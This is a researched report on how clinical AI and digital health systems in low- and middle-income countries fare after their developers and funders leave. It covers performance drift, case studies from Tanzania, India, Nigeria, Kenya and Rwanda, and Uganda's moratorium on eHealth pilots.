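# Keeping deployed AI systems monitored and safe after developers and funders leave

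## What a departing developer or funder leaves behind

Hospitals, clinics and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read X-rays and to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. In low- and middle-income countries, such a system often comes from a project in which an outside organisation builds it, a donor or company pays for the first few years, and a local health service uses it. The project has an end date, but the software can stay in use long after the people who understood it have moved to other jobs. A system is orphaned if it is still in use but nobody who can repair it is responsible for it.

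### The parties and how they leave

The developer built the system and can change it. The funder pays for a deployment for a limited time. The deployer, usually a hospital or health ministry, uses the system in its own services. The host controls the servers and accounts the system runs on, and may be in another country. For example, KenyaEMR, a Kenyan electronic record system built with American aid, ran on infrastructure in the United States, according to TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US*. The regulator decides whether a medical product may go on sale and can order it withdrawn. Patients bear the consequences of the system's errors and usually have no contract with any of the others.

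One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and co-funder of *Horizon 1000*, a pilot that starts in Rwanda. It and the Gates Foundation are committing $50 million in money, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028. In Nigeria, the foundation and the telecoms company MTN are backing an AI platform for maternal health with $25 million over four years (Gioino, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*, 2026). Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, has taken on part of the host's role by promising health projects $100 million in cloud credits and AI tools (Whitehead, *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*, 2026) over five years (Njaaga, *Sh13bn initiative targets global healthcare gaps through AI*). Funders do renew such programmes, but each has a date after which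 the deployer cannot count on anyone else to pay.

The end of a grant is the most predictable departure. It can leave a system without maintenance even when its developers are still in their jobs, because a university team may have no money to maintain what it built. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, suggest that researchers see new models as easier to fund and publish than the upkeep of old ones. This is their opinion, which they did not test.

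A company may fail, as Babylon Health did. Its failure put in doubt the future of Babyl, a telemedicine service then present in 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities and the subject of *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026). A company may also be sold to an owner with no interest in a small customer. Or it may stay in business but drop the product, so that the deployer can still call the company but no engineer works on the system any more.

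Cuts in government aid can come with almost no warning. The United States froze most foreign assistance in January 2025 and dissolved its aid agency, USAID, that July. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey answered by 76 HIV clinics and programmes in 32 countries. A third reported staff shortages or layoffs, and 21% reported disruption to patient records. All the respondents belonged to a research network, so small rural clinics may have fared differently. The survey did not cover AI, but an AI system needs the same staff and records. It may also need the internet. *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* reports that some clinics in Zambia lost the internet connection USAID had paid for and struggled to enter electronic records.

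### Four jobs that remain

Whoever leaves, somebody still has to do four things.

- Monitoring is the routine checking by which a deployer learns whether the system still works as it should.
- Reporting harm means telling people who can act, such as the regulator and other clinics with the same system, when it has injured a patient or nearly done so. A single clinic may see one odd case where ten clinics together would see a pattern.
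- Updating means changing the system when the medicine, equipment or software around it changes, and then testing it again on local data.
- Stopping requires a person with both the authority and the passwords to switch the system off, and a plan for the work that depended on it.

During a project, the developer's staff often do much of this though no one has written it down as a duty. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries. One described going through the AI's answers every day and reworking those that needed it. Another said that teams mostly react to problems as they come up. Interviewees also described relying heavily on foreign experts for risk assessment, and said regulators were only beginning to learn the subject. All of them came from projects with the same Canadian funder, so the interviews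 cannot show how common these arrangements are. Richer countries have gaps too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found plans for post-deployment surveillance in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Why a working system can be a failing one

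An AI model learns statistical patterns from past cases, and its answers are good only while present cases resemble them. When the resemblance weakens, the model doesn't crash but keeps returning scores that look as plausible as before, in the usual format. Ordinary software needs upkeep too, but a payroll program that added correctly in January will add correctly in June, and many software failures are obvious, such as a page that will not load or a printer that produces nothing.

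*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. All four had passed their tests before deployment, but their performance got worse. The study tracked discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is whether predicted risks match outcomes, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk deteriorate. One measure of calibration, the calibration slope, should be close to 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

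In the system that warned of deterioration on the wards, discrimination fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, then to 0.78. The calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in those six months, then to 0.71. Staff who checked only discrimination would have seen little wrong in the first six months, although the risk estimates that decided which patients they reviewed were already inaccurate.

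Four systems in one organisation are a small sample, and published findings differ on how fast such decline usually is, so a deployer cannot assume a standard period for which a model will stay useful. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) states that most clinical AI models lose a substantial part of their effectiveness within years. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland in which models that predicted death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year.

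### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three quantities describe most of what can go wrong with a system that sorts people into "flag" and "clear". Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram-reading system on past images from 115,973 women in the British screening programme, 1.7% of whom were found to have cancer within 39 months. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The system's sensitivity looks low because it includes cancers that doctors found only later, between screenings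 or at the next one. It was 91.3% for cancers found at the original screening. Any such figure depends on its reference standard, the trusted test or expert judgement used to check the system's answers.

In the first set of figures, about 173 of every 10,000 women have cancer, and the system flags 94 of them. It also wrongly flags 560 (5.7%) of the 9,827 women without cancer, so roughly one flagged woman in seven has cancer. If prevalence were half as high but sensitivity and specificity were the same, the proportion would fall to about one in thirteen. A system can therefore become less useful to a clinic even when neither measure changes.

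### What makes performance drift

Performance drift is a change in how well a system works after deployment, and it has several causes.

The simplest change is in the patients. Ong and colleagues tested a model that had learned from scans of healthy eyes to outline the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. In eyes with macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age, the model mistook diseased tissue for the choroid. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the link between input and correct answer does not, as when a model built on elderly patients is used on younger ones. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which may understate everyone's risk in a hospital where 20% have it.

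Even new equipment from the same maker can have a similar effect. In the British mammogram study, the AI recommended recalling 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older Hologic machine, and 10.9% when they came from a newer one. Recall rates alone do not show that accuracy fell, but they determine how many women a clinic must see again. Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. The alarm threshold, which they had set on 2016 data, was too sensitive. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A clinic whose developer has left would need permission to change the threshold and someone of its own to notice the excess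 recalls.

Clinical practice changes as well. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, a model trained on the old limit will classify some newly diagnosed patients as healthy. In this kind of change, called concept drift, the same measurements now have a different correct answer. A model's success can also make later data misleading. Dolin and colleagues describe patients who get extra care, avoid a return to hospital, and so look low-risk in the data. Routine problems with records may matter more than any of these changes. In Kopanitsa's study, missing or late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, were associated with worsening calibration far more consistently than changes in patients' demographics were, though this does not prove that they caused it.

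Changes to the software around a model can make it less accurate, even if the patients stay the same. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a model that predicted heart failure and stroke from records up to the end of 2013. Its accuracy fell gradually, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015, just as a new system of diagnosis codes came into use. File format can also affect a model's output. Ong and colleagues exported one eye scan in three ways, and the same model outlined it correctly in only one of the three versions. If a deployer rents a language model over the internet, the supplier can also change the model itself. In a study that Guan and colleagues cite, GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology examination questions when it was asked them again several months later, though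 some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

The last cause is automation bias, in which users come to trust the system too much. Suppose a nurse rechecks every X-ray that the software clears, but stops after a year of agreeing with it. The software is as accurate as before, but its misses now affect patients, as will any later decline in its accuracy. There is little direct evidence of this from poorer countries. The closest evidence in the interview study is a researcher's remark about students who write their English emails with ChatGPT because they do not trust their own writing.

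### A sudden stop and unattended running

When supporters leave, some systems stop working because a licence lapses or nobody pays for the server. Patients immediately stop getting results and follow-up calls, and the damage is greatest where the clinic has given up its older way of working. Physicians for Human Rights' *The System is Folding in on Itself* (2025) describes a similar failure without AI in Kenya, where rapid tuberculosis testing machines stood idle after the aid cuts because the chemicals they need had run out. But staff notice this kind of failure right away, so they can complain, send patients elsewhere or go back to paper.

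Other systems keep running with nobody in charge of them, perhaps on a clinic laptop that needs no outside server. These systems do harm by giving wrong answers, each of which looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Suppose a clinic sees 100 people with tuberculosis a year and relies on software to read their chest X-rays. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, 20 more of them go home undiagnosed each year, and some infect their families. No single missed case shows that the software has become less accurate. If specificity falls, more healthy people undergo tests and treatment they do not need.

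A departure can also cause drift while leaving nobody to notice it. Physicians for Human Rights found that the cuts in Kenya disrupted health data systems and hampered outbreak detection, while clinics merged services and some patients changed medicines. Any of these changes could alter the patients or the data that reach a model. The organisation interviewed health workers and did not study AI, so the link to drift is an inference, but it fits Kopanitsa's finding about missing inputs.

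Either outcome can be the worse one. A sudden stop protects patients from a system that has become unreliable, if staff can still do the work themselves. But if the only person who could read X-rays left when the software arrived, switching it off means nobody reads them.

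## What happened to digital health projects when their supporters left

The best evidence about what happens after supporters leave comes from older, simpler technology than AI: text messages, recorded phone calls, tablets and electronic patient records. People who work on such projects complain of "pilotitis". *Ten lessons learnt* (Chamberlain, Dutt and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for the many small digital projects that never grow and end when the first grant runs out. Uganda's government eventually responded with a moratorium on new pilots. Large projects were vulnerable too. SMS for Life covered all of Tanzania before it ended, and KenyaEMR held the records of most Kenyans on HIV treatment when American funding stopped.

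### SMS for Life in Tanzania

SMS for Life tracked which clinics had run out of malaria medicine. Once a week, a trained health worker in each clinic texted in the stock of quinine and four other treatments. The counts went onto a dashboard for district medical officers, the health ministry and the donors, in the hope that officials would resupply clinics that had run out. A worker who replied promptly earned phone credit worth about 70 US cents. The drug company Novartis developed the system with Google, IBM and the Roll Back Malaria partnership. It went nationwide in 2011, covered more than 5,000 health facilities, and ended in 2015 without a final evaluation.

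*The complexity of scaling up an mHealth intervention* (Sant Fruchtman, Mbuyita and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the project's history from 61 project documents and interviews with 28 people. The technology was reliable and clinic staff liked it, but the ministry never took the cost into its own budget. Swiss government aid and Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit, covered the early costs, and the ministry had agreed in writing to take over the costs and management in January 2012. As that date approached, the ministry asked for more time. It asked again the following year, and Medicines for Malaria Venture extended its funding to March 2013. From April 2014, the project was funded from a grant to Tanzania by the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

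SMS for Life reportedly cost $47,000 to $55,300 a month to run, or roughly $10 per facility. The project's managers considered this cheap, but the system tracked only a handful of medicines for one disease. Most of the money went on text messages and phone credit. If 5,000 facilities had all replied on time every week, the credit alone would have cost about $15,000 a month. One interviewee said the government had to consider whether to spend half a million dollars a year on the system or on drugs. Meanwhile, a different donor was backing a rival text-message system, ILS Gateway, which tracked 20 products. A Global Fund audit put its cost at $60,000 a year, compared with $600,000 for SMS for Life. However, nobody made a proper economic comparison of the two, and users found ILS Gateway harder to use.

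The managers had also believed SMS for Life needed no maintenance. Its interface stayed the same from 2009 to 2015, while the ministry changed its treatment policies, its supply chain and its other information systems. The system could not exchange data with the national health information system, and its server was in the United Kingdom, which became a political problem. Each clinic had only one trained person, and often stopped reporting when that person moved to another job.

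It is hard to say what Tanzania lost when the system ended. When clinics reported that they had run out of a medicine, often nothing happened, because the country had none, the district had no transport, or a clinic with spare stock would not share it without knowing when the next delivery would come. Shortages became less common, especially from 2014, but most interviewees credited changes in how Tanzania bought and delivered medicines. An outside evaluation in 2013 had identified several problems that nobody fixed. The reconstruction relies on people's memories, its district interviews covered only two districts, and one author worked for Novartis. Still, its most useful part is the dates of the missed takeover, which come from project records as well as memory. The money did not arrive even though the ministry had signed an agreement to pay.

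### A handover to the Indian government

India is the clearest example of a completed handover. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, designed three phone services for the state of Bihar between 2011 and 2013, with money from donors including the Gates Foundation and USAID. Kilkari made weekly recorded calls to families with a pregnant woman or a new baby. Mobile Academy trained community health workers by phone. Mobile Kunji gave health workers a deck of illustrated cards and recorded audio to use on home visits. In April 2019 the national government took over Kilkari and Mobile Academy, but not Mobile Kunji. Kilkari had reached 10 million subscribers by then.

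Chamberlain and colleagues draw ten lessons from this.

1. Poor users cannot carry the cost. Families paid about one US cent a week for Kilkari, and the mobile operators kept 80% to 90% of the revenue, so the rest could not pay for the face-to-face marketing that rural families needed.
2. The version that goes national is not the version in the pilot. In Bihar, Kilkari was part of a wider campaign with mass media and community work, which the national government did not copy.
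3. An affordable service is a worse one. Families got one call a week and not two, in a common Hindi and not their own dialect. The calls came at any time from 8:00 to 20:30, because calling only at the hours women preferred would have needed far more phone lines.
4. Every component needs a fresh look before expansion, including whether the technical partners have senior engineers in the country.
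5. A service has to be simple to run. Some 144,000 health workers had used Mobile Kunji over seven years, and research had found health benefits, but a national version would have meant printing cards for a million workers and training each of them for at least a day.
6. Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, can be expensive to keep. Sometimes only the company that wrote it can maintain it, and government rules may forbid a contract unless three companies bid.
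7. Informed consent is difficult to obtain from people who have never heard of the internet. The government exempted Kilkari from the telecoms regulator's consent rules and let families unsubscribe at the end of each call.
8. Large databases go out of date. Rural people change their SIM cards often, and the number on a woman's record may belong to a male relative.
9. Working with a government takes a lot of staff time. Agreement on the scope of the national service, and approval to start, took six months.
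10. The partners should settle at the start who does what, how they will manage the service together and how it will pass to the government, which should have some of its own money in it from the beginning.

Two decisions seem to have mattered most. BBC Media Action tried charging users while it still had three and a half years of donor funding, so when that failed it had time to turn to the government. It also paid once for permanent software licences with no capacity limit and made sure they could pass to the government at no extra cost, so a lapsed licence could not stop the services after the handover.

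The ten lessons come mostly from people who worked for BBC Media Action, and they include no measurements of how the services performed after April 2019. The earlier numbers are also uncertain. The lessons give 206,000 graduates of Mobile Academy by April 2019, whereas *A tale of ‘politics and stars aligning’* (Singh, Scott and colleagues, 2021) gives 180,500 a month earlier. The Indian case is good evidence that a government can take over a digital service, but much weaker evidence about how well the service performed afterwards.

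Singh and colleagues interviewed 19 people about Mobile Academy and four other digital tools for Indian health workers. A handover could stall even when the government had the money, because officials were afraid to sign large contracts that someone might question years later. The organisation behind an app for screening adults for chronic diseases intended to leave eventually, but had not agreed a realistic exit plan with the ministry. Every tool had depended on a champion in government, and these officials get moved to new posts. Tools backed by rigorous studies looked no more secure than those backed only by anecdotes. All five tools were still running at the time, so the interviewees' views on survival were partly predictions. None of the interviewees was a front-line health worker.

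### Ondo State, a year later

Researchers rarely go back to a digital health project after it ends. *Sustainability of the Effects and Impacts of Using Digital Technology* (Akeju, Okusanya and colleagues, 2022) revisits one in Ondo State, in south-western Nigeria. From March 2017 to March 2019, the project gave tablets to 62 clinics. The tablets had training videos on pregnancy and childbirth, and an app that stored patient records, sent figures to local officials and guided staff towards a diagnosis or a referral. Thirty-seven of the clinics had no 3G signal and got a satellite link. A Nigerian company, InStrat, trained the staff, and an American charity, Vecna Cares, owned the app. The project's planners assumed that funding would continue for another two years after the first two.

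The project did not continue, and by August 2019 the satellite links were off in all 37 clinics. State officials had spoken of the project as their own but had not funded it.

Twelve months after the project ended, the researchers judged that four of its five results had lasted: staff motivation, staff confidence, the standard of care, and wider interest in digital health in the state. The best evidence is for the standard of care. The project's videos had taught staff to use a partograph, a chart for following the progress of labour. Between the two evaluations, the number of births charted this way rose from 864 to 1,781 in project clinics and fell from 1,663 to 1,085 in comparison clinics. Antenatal visits rose by 2.8% in project clinics and fell by 21.9% in comparison clinics. These figures come from clinic registers, but some of the difference may have nothing to do with the videos.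 The project chose its areas for their poor phone coverage rather than at random, and the comparison clinics started with almost twice as many charted births. The evidence for motivation and confidence is thinner. It comes from interviews in which 24 people told stories about the most important change they had seen.

Reliable data was the result that did not last. Staff had been able to send their figures to a screen at the local government office by pressing a button. Now they carried paper registers there every month, and officials rang to complain when the registers were late. Staff also lost the app's guidance. One clinic head said staff had not known what they were doing before the app came. The other 25 clinics used the ordinary mobile network, and the study does not report separately whether their app kept working.

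The knowledge people gained from the project lasted at least a year without funding, but the part that needed a connection and a remote server was gone within months.

### Kenya's patient records and the aid freeze of 2025

KenyaEMR, an electronic record system built with American aid, started in 2011–12, mainly for HIV and tuberculosis care. By December 2024, it was in more than 2,400 health facilities and covered over 90% of Kenyans on HIV treatment, according to *Maturity assessment of KenyaEMR* (Saleh, Kariuki and colleagues, 2026). The system was open-source, so Kenya could keep using the code without anyone's permission.

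In August 2024, five months before the freeze, Saleh and colleagues asked 32 people who knew the system, including officials of the Kenyan ministry and of US agencies, to score 39 aspects of it from 1 to 5. Standards and data exchange averaged 4.4, while management and workforce averaged 2.3, with scores of 2 for the financing plan and for raising money. National and county budgets did not provide for the system's infrastructure. The ministry was short of programmers and did not have the job descriptions of the people who kept KenyaEMR running, which partner organisations held. There was a plan for keeping the system running in an emergency, but many counties knew little about it. The scores are opinions, and several of the people who gave them had a stake in the system, but they were not influenced by hindsight.

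The United States funded much of Kenya's health care. Physicians for Human Rights puts USAID's commitments to Kenya for 2020–2025 at about $2.5 billion, four-fifths of it for health. The US funding freeze in January 2025 also hit PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV. *Early impacts of the PEPFAR stop‐work order* (Lankiewicz, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) reports that PEPFAR worked through more than 450 main partner organisations in 55 countries. In The Standard's *Exit USAID enter G2G*, one person recalled that "Stop work order meant stopping everything," including switching off the computers.

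Accounts differ on what happened next to KenyaEMR. Powell, Lagomarsino and Melamed (2025) write in *The Data Crisis Following USAID's Withdrawal* that it "went dark" because a USAID-funded partner ran the server, although the government managed the system. They quote a letter of 28 March 2025 in which Kenyan civil society groups said they had multiple reports of public clinics across the country going back to paper registers. The ministry replied on 4 April that patient data were safe on its own servers and unaffected by the suspension of aid. But officials, especially in HIV programmes, told Muchangi that they still lacked full access to systems USAID had supported (*Duale wants health data moved to local servers*, 2025). TechCabal gives another account, in which the systems were on infrastructure in the United States.

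The ministry's public reassurance is also hard to reconcile with what it was telling its own government. *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of 'domino effect' of US health cuts* (Jerving, 2025) reports that on 10 March the ministry had sent President William Ruto and the cabinet a briefing warning that the cuts had left data systems vulnerable. In a report of the same date, which Muchangi quotes, the ministry listed KenyaEMR among the platforms that now had "maintenance gaps and technology shortages".

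Some of the conflicting accounts may be describing different things. A clinic can go on entering records while officials in Nairobi lose access to the database behind them, and Muchangi describes a loss of "backend access" to the primary data. Nobody has published a count of the clinics that went back to paper, or of how long they stayed there. The accounts do establish that the ministry had depended on outside organisations to maintain the system, and that some of its own officials lost access to data about Kenyan patients. In May the health minister, Aden Duale, called for Kenya's health data to move to local platforms.

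AI research in Kenya relied on the same arrangement. *Machine learning to improve HIV screening using routine data in Kenya* used data from the National Data Warehouse, a collection of individual patient records. Palladium Kenya, which PEPFAR funded, managed the project that supported the warehouse, and its work for the ministry also included AI tools. When one funder stops paying, a screening model built on such data can immediately lose its supply of new records, its engineers and the data needed to check it.

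### Murang'a and Babyl

The AfyaKE hospital system stopped working in October 2026, and the parties disagree about who shut it off. Public hospitals in Murang'a County, Kenya, had used it for registration, patient records, laboratory work, pharmacy, referrals and billing. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Murang’a Governor Accuses Government of Shutting Down AfyaKE Hospital System* that the county's governor blamed the national government, which wanted hospitals on its own platform. The Ministry of Health answered that AfyaKE was a private arrangement between the county and its developers, and that the ministry did not own, control or manage the system or have its source code. The ministry had included a platform called Afya KE in its list of key systems in March 2025, but it is unclear from the list whether this was the one in Murang'a.

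The system ran in 165 facilities, according to the county, which began moving them to the national platform and expected two or three days of disruption. Gitonga reports in *MoH dispute with Murang'a lands in court as digital system switches off* that patients' documents had meanwhile disappeared from the system and that the county went to court to have it restored. The case may establish who was right, but that made little difference to the hospitals, which had come to depend on one system for nearly every department and could not turn it back on themselves.

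Babyl, the Rwandan telemedicine service, had reached most of the country's primary health facilities but still stopped operating in 2023, as its parent company, Babylon, collapsed. Sources disagree on why it stopped, so the collapse may not be the whole explanation. They also disagree on how many people had used it. A ministry can ask a donor for an extension, as Tanzania's did twice, but it has less to offer an insolvent company, whose administrators work for the creditors.

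### How many pilots survive

No reliable survival rate is available to show whether these cases are typical. Singh and colleagues write that over 600 digital health pilots and programmes began worldwide in the past decade, but they do not say how many are left, and they cite a 2013 report on South Africa for the figure. *Factors influencing the sustainability of digital health interventions in low-resource settings* (McCool, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) states that most pilots never became routine services, but it also gives no count. Calculating a rate would require listing every pilot that began in a given period and checking whether each was still running on a fixed date.

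McCool and colleagues report what became of five digital health projects they had worked on. Three were still available in 2020: a Kenyan app that trains health workers in emergency care, a text service for pregnant women in New Zealand, and an Indian text service for people who want to stop smoking. A Tanzanian app for family planning advice had stopped on the mainland, according to their table, but was running at scale in Zanzibar. The fifth, a stop-smoking text service in Samoa, was unavailable. Because the researchers chose projects from their own work, the share still available can't be generalized to other pilots.

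The Samoan service had much of what advisers recommend. New Zealand paid for it, the Samoan ministry was involved early, and a small, non-randomised trial found that more people quit smoking than before. The ministry received a licence to run the service but had still not launched it two years later. McCool and colleagues blame a reorganisation of the ministry, fatigue with short foreign projects, and a lack of staff and money for costs that had not been apparent during the pilot. Their evaluation had missed much of the work done by ministry employees who were not named in the budget.

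A project can also keep running while reaching the wrong people. The Indian stop-smoking service signed up 180,000 people in its first month, but its organisers later noticed that recruitment by phone call had enrolled people who had never smoked, and they continued the service. If they had left before noticing, it could have kept texting non-smokers for years and still been counted as a project that survived.

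### What the advice on leaving is based on

There is much advice on how a funder should leave. Milenova, Thusini and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research behind it in *Exit strategies for health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*. They screened 12,837 records and kept 23 articles describing 22 studies. Most concerned care for mothers and newborns, or sexual health and family planning. They identified eight components of an exit strategy from this research.

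| Component | What it involves | Articles that discuss it (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles and values | Funder, government and community agree on what should continue | 13 |
| Resource stability | Several sources of money, or a place inside an existing service | 17 |
| Operational linkages | Work through existing institutions, not beside them | 13 |
| Local champions | People who will argue for the service after the funder has gone | 10 |
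| Staff care and capacity | Training, clear roles, pay and recognition | 20 |
| Leadership and partnerships | Trained managers, and support from several levels of government | 18 |
| Flexibility of exit | Freedom to change the timetable and activities | 21 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Checks before, during and after the transfer | 23 |

In Zimbabwe, a mental health programme that relied on volunteers lost many of them to exhaustion. In Uganda, health workers moved from donor contracts to the government payroll after districts worked out what the extra wages would cost.

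But the review cannot show that any of the eight components helps a project survive. Milenova and colleagues extracted no data on outcomes, so they did not compare projects with and without a given component. They also excluded projects that had never put an exit or sustainability plan into practice, which such a comparison would need. Monitoring, for example, appears in all 23 articles. If abandoned projects did just as much monitoring, then it makes no difference to survival, but the review's data cannot be used to check this. The selection criteria also shaped the list, because a study had to mention at least two of sustained motivation, resources, capacity and linkages to qualify, and versions of these appear among the eight components.

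The individual cases also don't fit the list of eight components neatly. SMS for Life had strong champions during its pilot, training for staff and a written promise of government money, but it still ended. None of the 22 studies reviewed was about a digital system, and the review's last search was in January 2023, two years before the American aid freeze. The components are best used as questions to ask before a funder leaves, though having answers to all of them doesn't guarantee that a system will last.

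*The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* (Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues, 2026) compares two American programmes in Uganda, using interviews with about 100 officials, health workers and donor representatives. Interviewees thought that gains in maternal care held up after the funder left, while HIV services did less well. The government had put the new midwives and nurses on its own payroll, but not the staff paid by PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, who included data managers and clerks as well as counsellors. Maternal care was also a higher priority for politicians, found other foreign donors and had lower recurring costs, so the payroll difference doesn't fully explain the result. Still, AI systems need staff similar to data clerks, and a government under pressure will probably keep midwives before them.

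### Causes of failure, and what carries over to AI

The published accounts of these cases don't report any system ending because its software broke. SMS for Life and the Ondo project ran out of people willing to pay the recurring bills for text messages and satellite links, respectively. KenyaEMR's weak points were its funding and, on most accounts, its hosting. In Murang'a, the argument is about ownership. Samoa's ministry had a working service but nobody to operate it. Mobile Kunji worked and had evidence to support it, but it was too awkward to buy and distribute.

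Technical faults did contribute. SMS for Life might have been harder to drop if it had been better maintained and able to exchange data with the ministry's other systems. But those faults came from a decision not to budget for maintenance. Technical failure may also be more common than the record suggests, because a pilot whose software never worked is unlikely to reach 5,000 clinics or attract researchers ten years later.

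The causes related to money, hosting and ownership apply to AI with little change. A clinic that rents a language model pays for use, much as SMS for Life paid for messages, so the bill grows as people use the service more. A ministry that could not find $50,000 a month for a popular text-message service would have no easier time paying that much for an AI service. India's experience showed that the national version of a project differs from the pilot, and this matters even more for AI. Kilkari's recorded advice remained true when the service reached new states, but a model that was accurate in Bihar may be wrong more often among patients elsewhere.

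This record, however, contains almost no evidence about performance drift, because most of these systems stored, counted or delivered information and made no predictions. If a nurse texts that there are twelve boxes of quinine on the shelf, anyone can check that day's count by recounting the boxes. The app in Ondo did suggest diagnoses, but the follow-up did not test whether they were correct. Hospitals therefore cannot use the history of digital health to estimate how often, or how soon, an unattended AI system becomes unsafe.

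Recovery may also be harder with AI. Clinics in Ondo, and by most reports in Kenya, went back to paper, which was slow but held the same kind of information. Ondo's lasting gains came from videos that taught health workers skills. An AI system can read a clinic's X-rays without teaching staff to read them, and might even leave them less able to do so, although none of these studies examined that.

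The largest difference between digital health projects and AI systems is in what counts as survival. Researchers who study digital health usually ask whether a service is still available, which is a fair test for a weekly call about pregnancy. That test is inadequate for AI because it would count a system as a success even if it had been missing tuberculosis for two years after its supporters left.

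## Deciding whether to admit a new system: national moratoria on pilots

Turning away a system that nobody will look after is easiest before any clinic depends on it. Every health ministry therefore has to decide whether to admit projects that have no plan for how they will end. The strictest response is a moratorium, a government order that halts new projects of a given kind until certain conditions are met. Uganda issued one in January 2012.

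### Uganda's order

Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, reprint a well-known map of the digital health pilots in Uganda in 2010. The projects had little coordination and few ways to share information. The World Bank's *ICTs to transform health in Africa* puts the number at more than 50 and predicts that most will never move beyond the pilot stage, because their designers did not plan for growth or for exchanging data with other systems. A map can show that there were many projects but not how many did the same job, and Labrique and colleagues call them only "potentially redundant".

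The Ministry of Health's order (reference ADM 45/273/01) halted new eHealth projects, which use information technology in health care, until the ministry had developed comprehensive policy guidelines. The halt was subject to certain administrative approvals, according to Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD. Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015), two of whom worked at the ministry, come closest to an official explanation in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment*. They wrote that the aim was to strengthen oversight and regulation so that public and donor money would do the most good. According to Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017), in *Beyond pilotitis*, future projects had to give priority to exchanging data with other systems, to sustainability, and to the ministry's rules on data and cyber law. An AI system could meet all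 these conditions and still give wrong answers, because none of them concerns accuracy.

Accounts differ on how much the order stopped. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings* describes a halt to all national mobile health initiatives. *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing and 2 more* (2012), a message on the dhis2-users mailing list, includes a copied post that links to a photo labelled "Uganda MoH mHealth Stop Work Order". Zere and the ministry's staff say the order halted only new activities.

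In practice, the order also seems to have limited the expansion of existing pilots. Huang and colleagues call mTrac, which had begun in two districts in 2009–10, one of "only a handful" of initiatives that the ministry approved for expansion during the moratorium. Health workers used their own phones to text weekly counts of disease cases and malaria medicines, following the ministry's existing forms. The system was in about 1,000 health facilities by March 2012 and in every government facility a year later. International donors paid most of the $4.5 million start-up cost. The ministry took on some running costs, such as internet connections and software maintenance, but not the cost of text messages.

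Somebody also had to review the projects, and readers' comments on McCann (2012), *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, give some idea of how this began. One reader wrote that the ministry and UNICEF were hiring a consultant to help establish an eHealth technical working group. Another, a member of the group, said it was "sifting through a lot of pilots" for ones that fitted the ministry's framework and could last and grow.

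### The guidelines that were meant to end it

The guidelines took years. The ministry developed a national eHealth policy and strategy in 2013, but in January 2015 it was consulting on "draft 0" of a new framework, and Mukooyo and colleagues still described agreement on the rules as a condition for lifting the moratorium. The ministry's workshop that month drew 163 people, who could each post one card naming a priority. Of the 132 cards they posted, 36 concerned information services, 31 technical standards and two financial management. People may have cared about money without choosing it as their one priority, but it was evidently not what had brought most of them to the workshop.

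The next strategy, the Ugandan Ministry of Health's *Uganda National eHealth Strategy 2017*, covers 2017 to 2021 and reads like a draft. One passage promises better information sharing "across the Tanzanian health sector". MEASURE Evaluation's *Building a Strong and Interoperable Digital Health Information System for Uganda* (2018) reports that Uganda launched the policy and strategy in May 2018. Yet in *The Uganda Health Information and Digital Health Strategic Plan 2020/21-2024/25* (2021), the ministry still called the strategy a draft and listed its digital health policy as awaiting approval. Perhaps the ministry launched documents that the government had not formally adopted.

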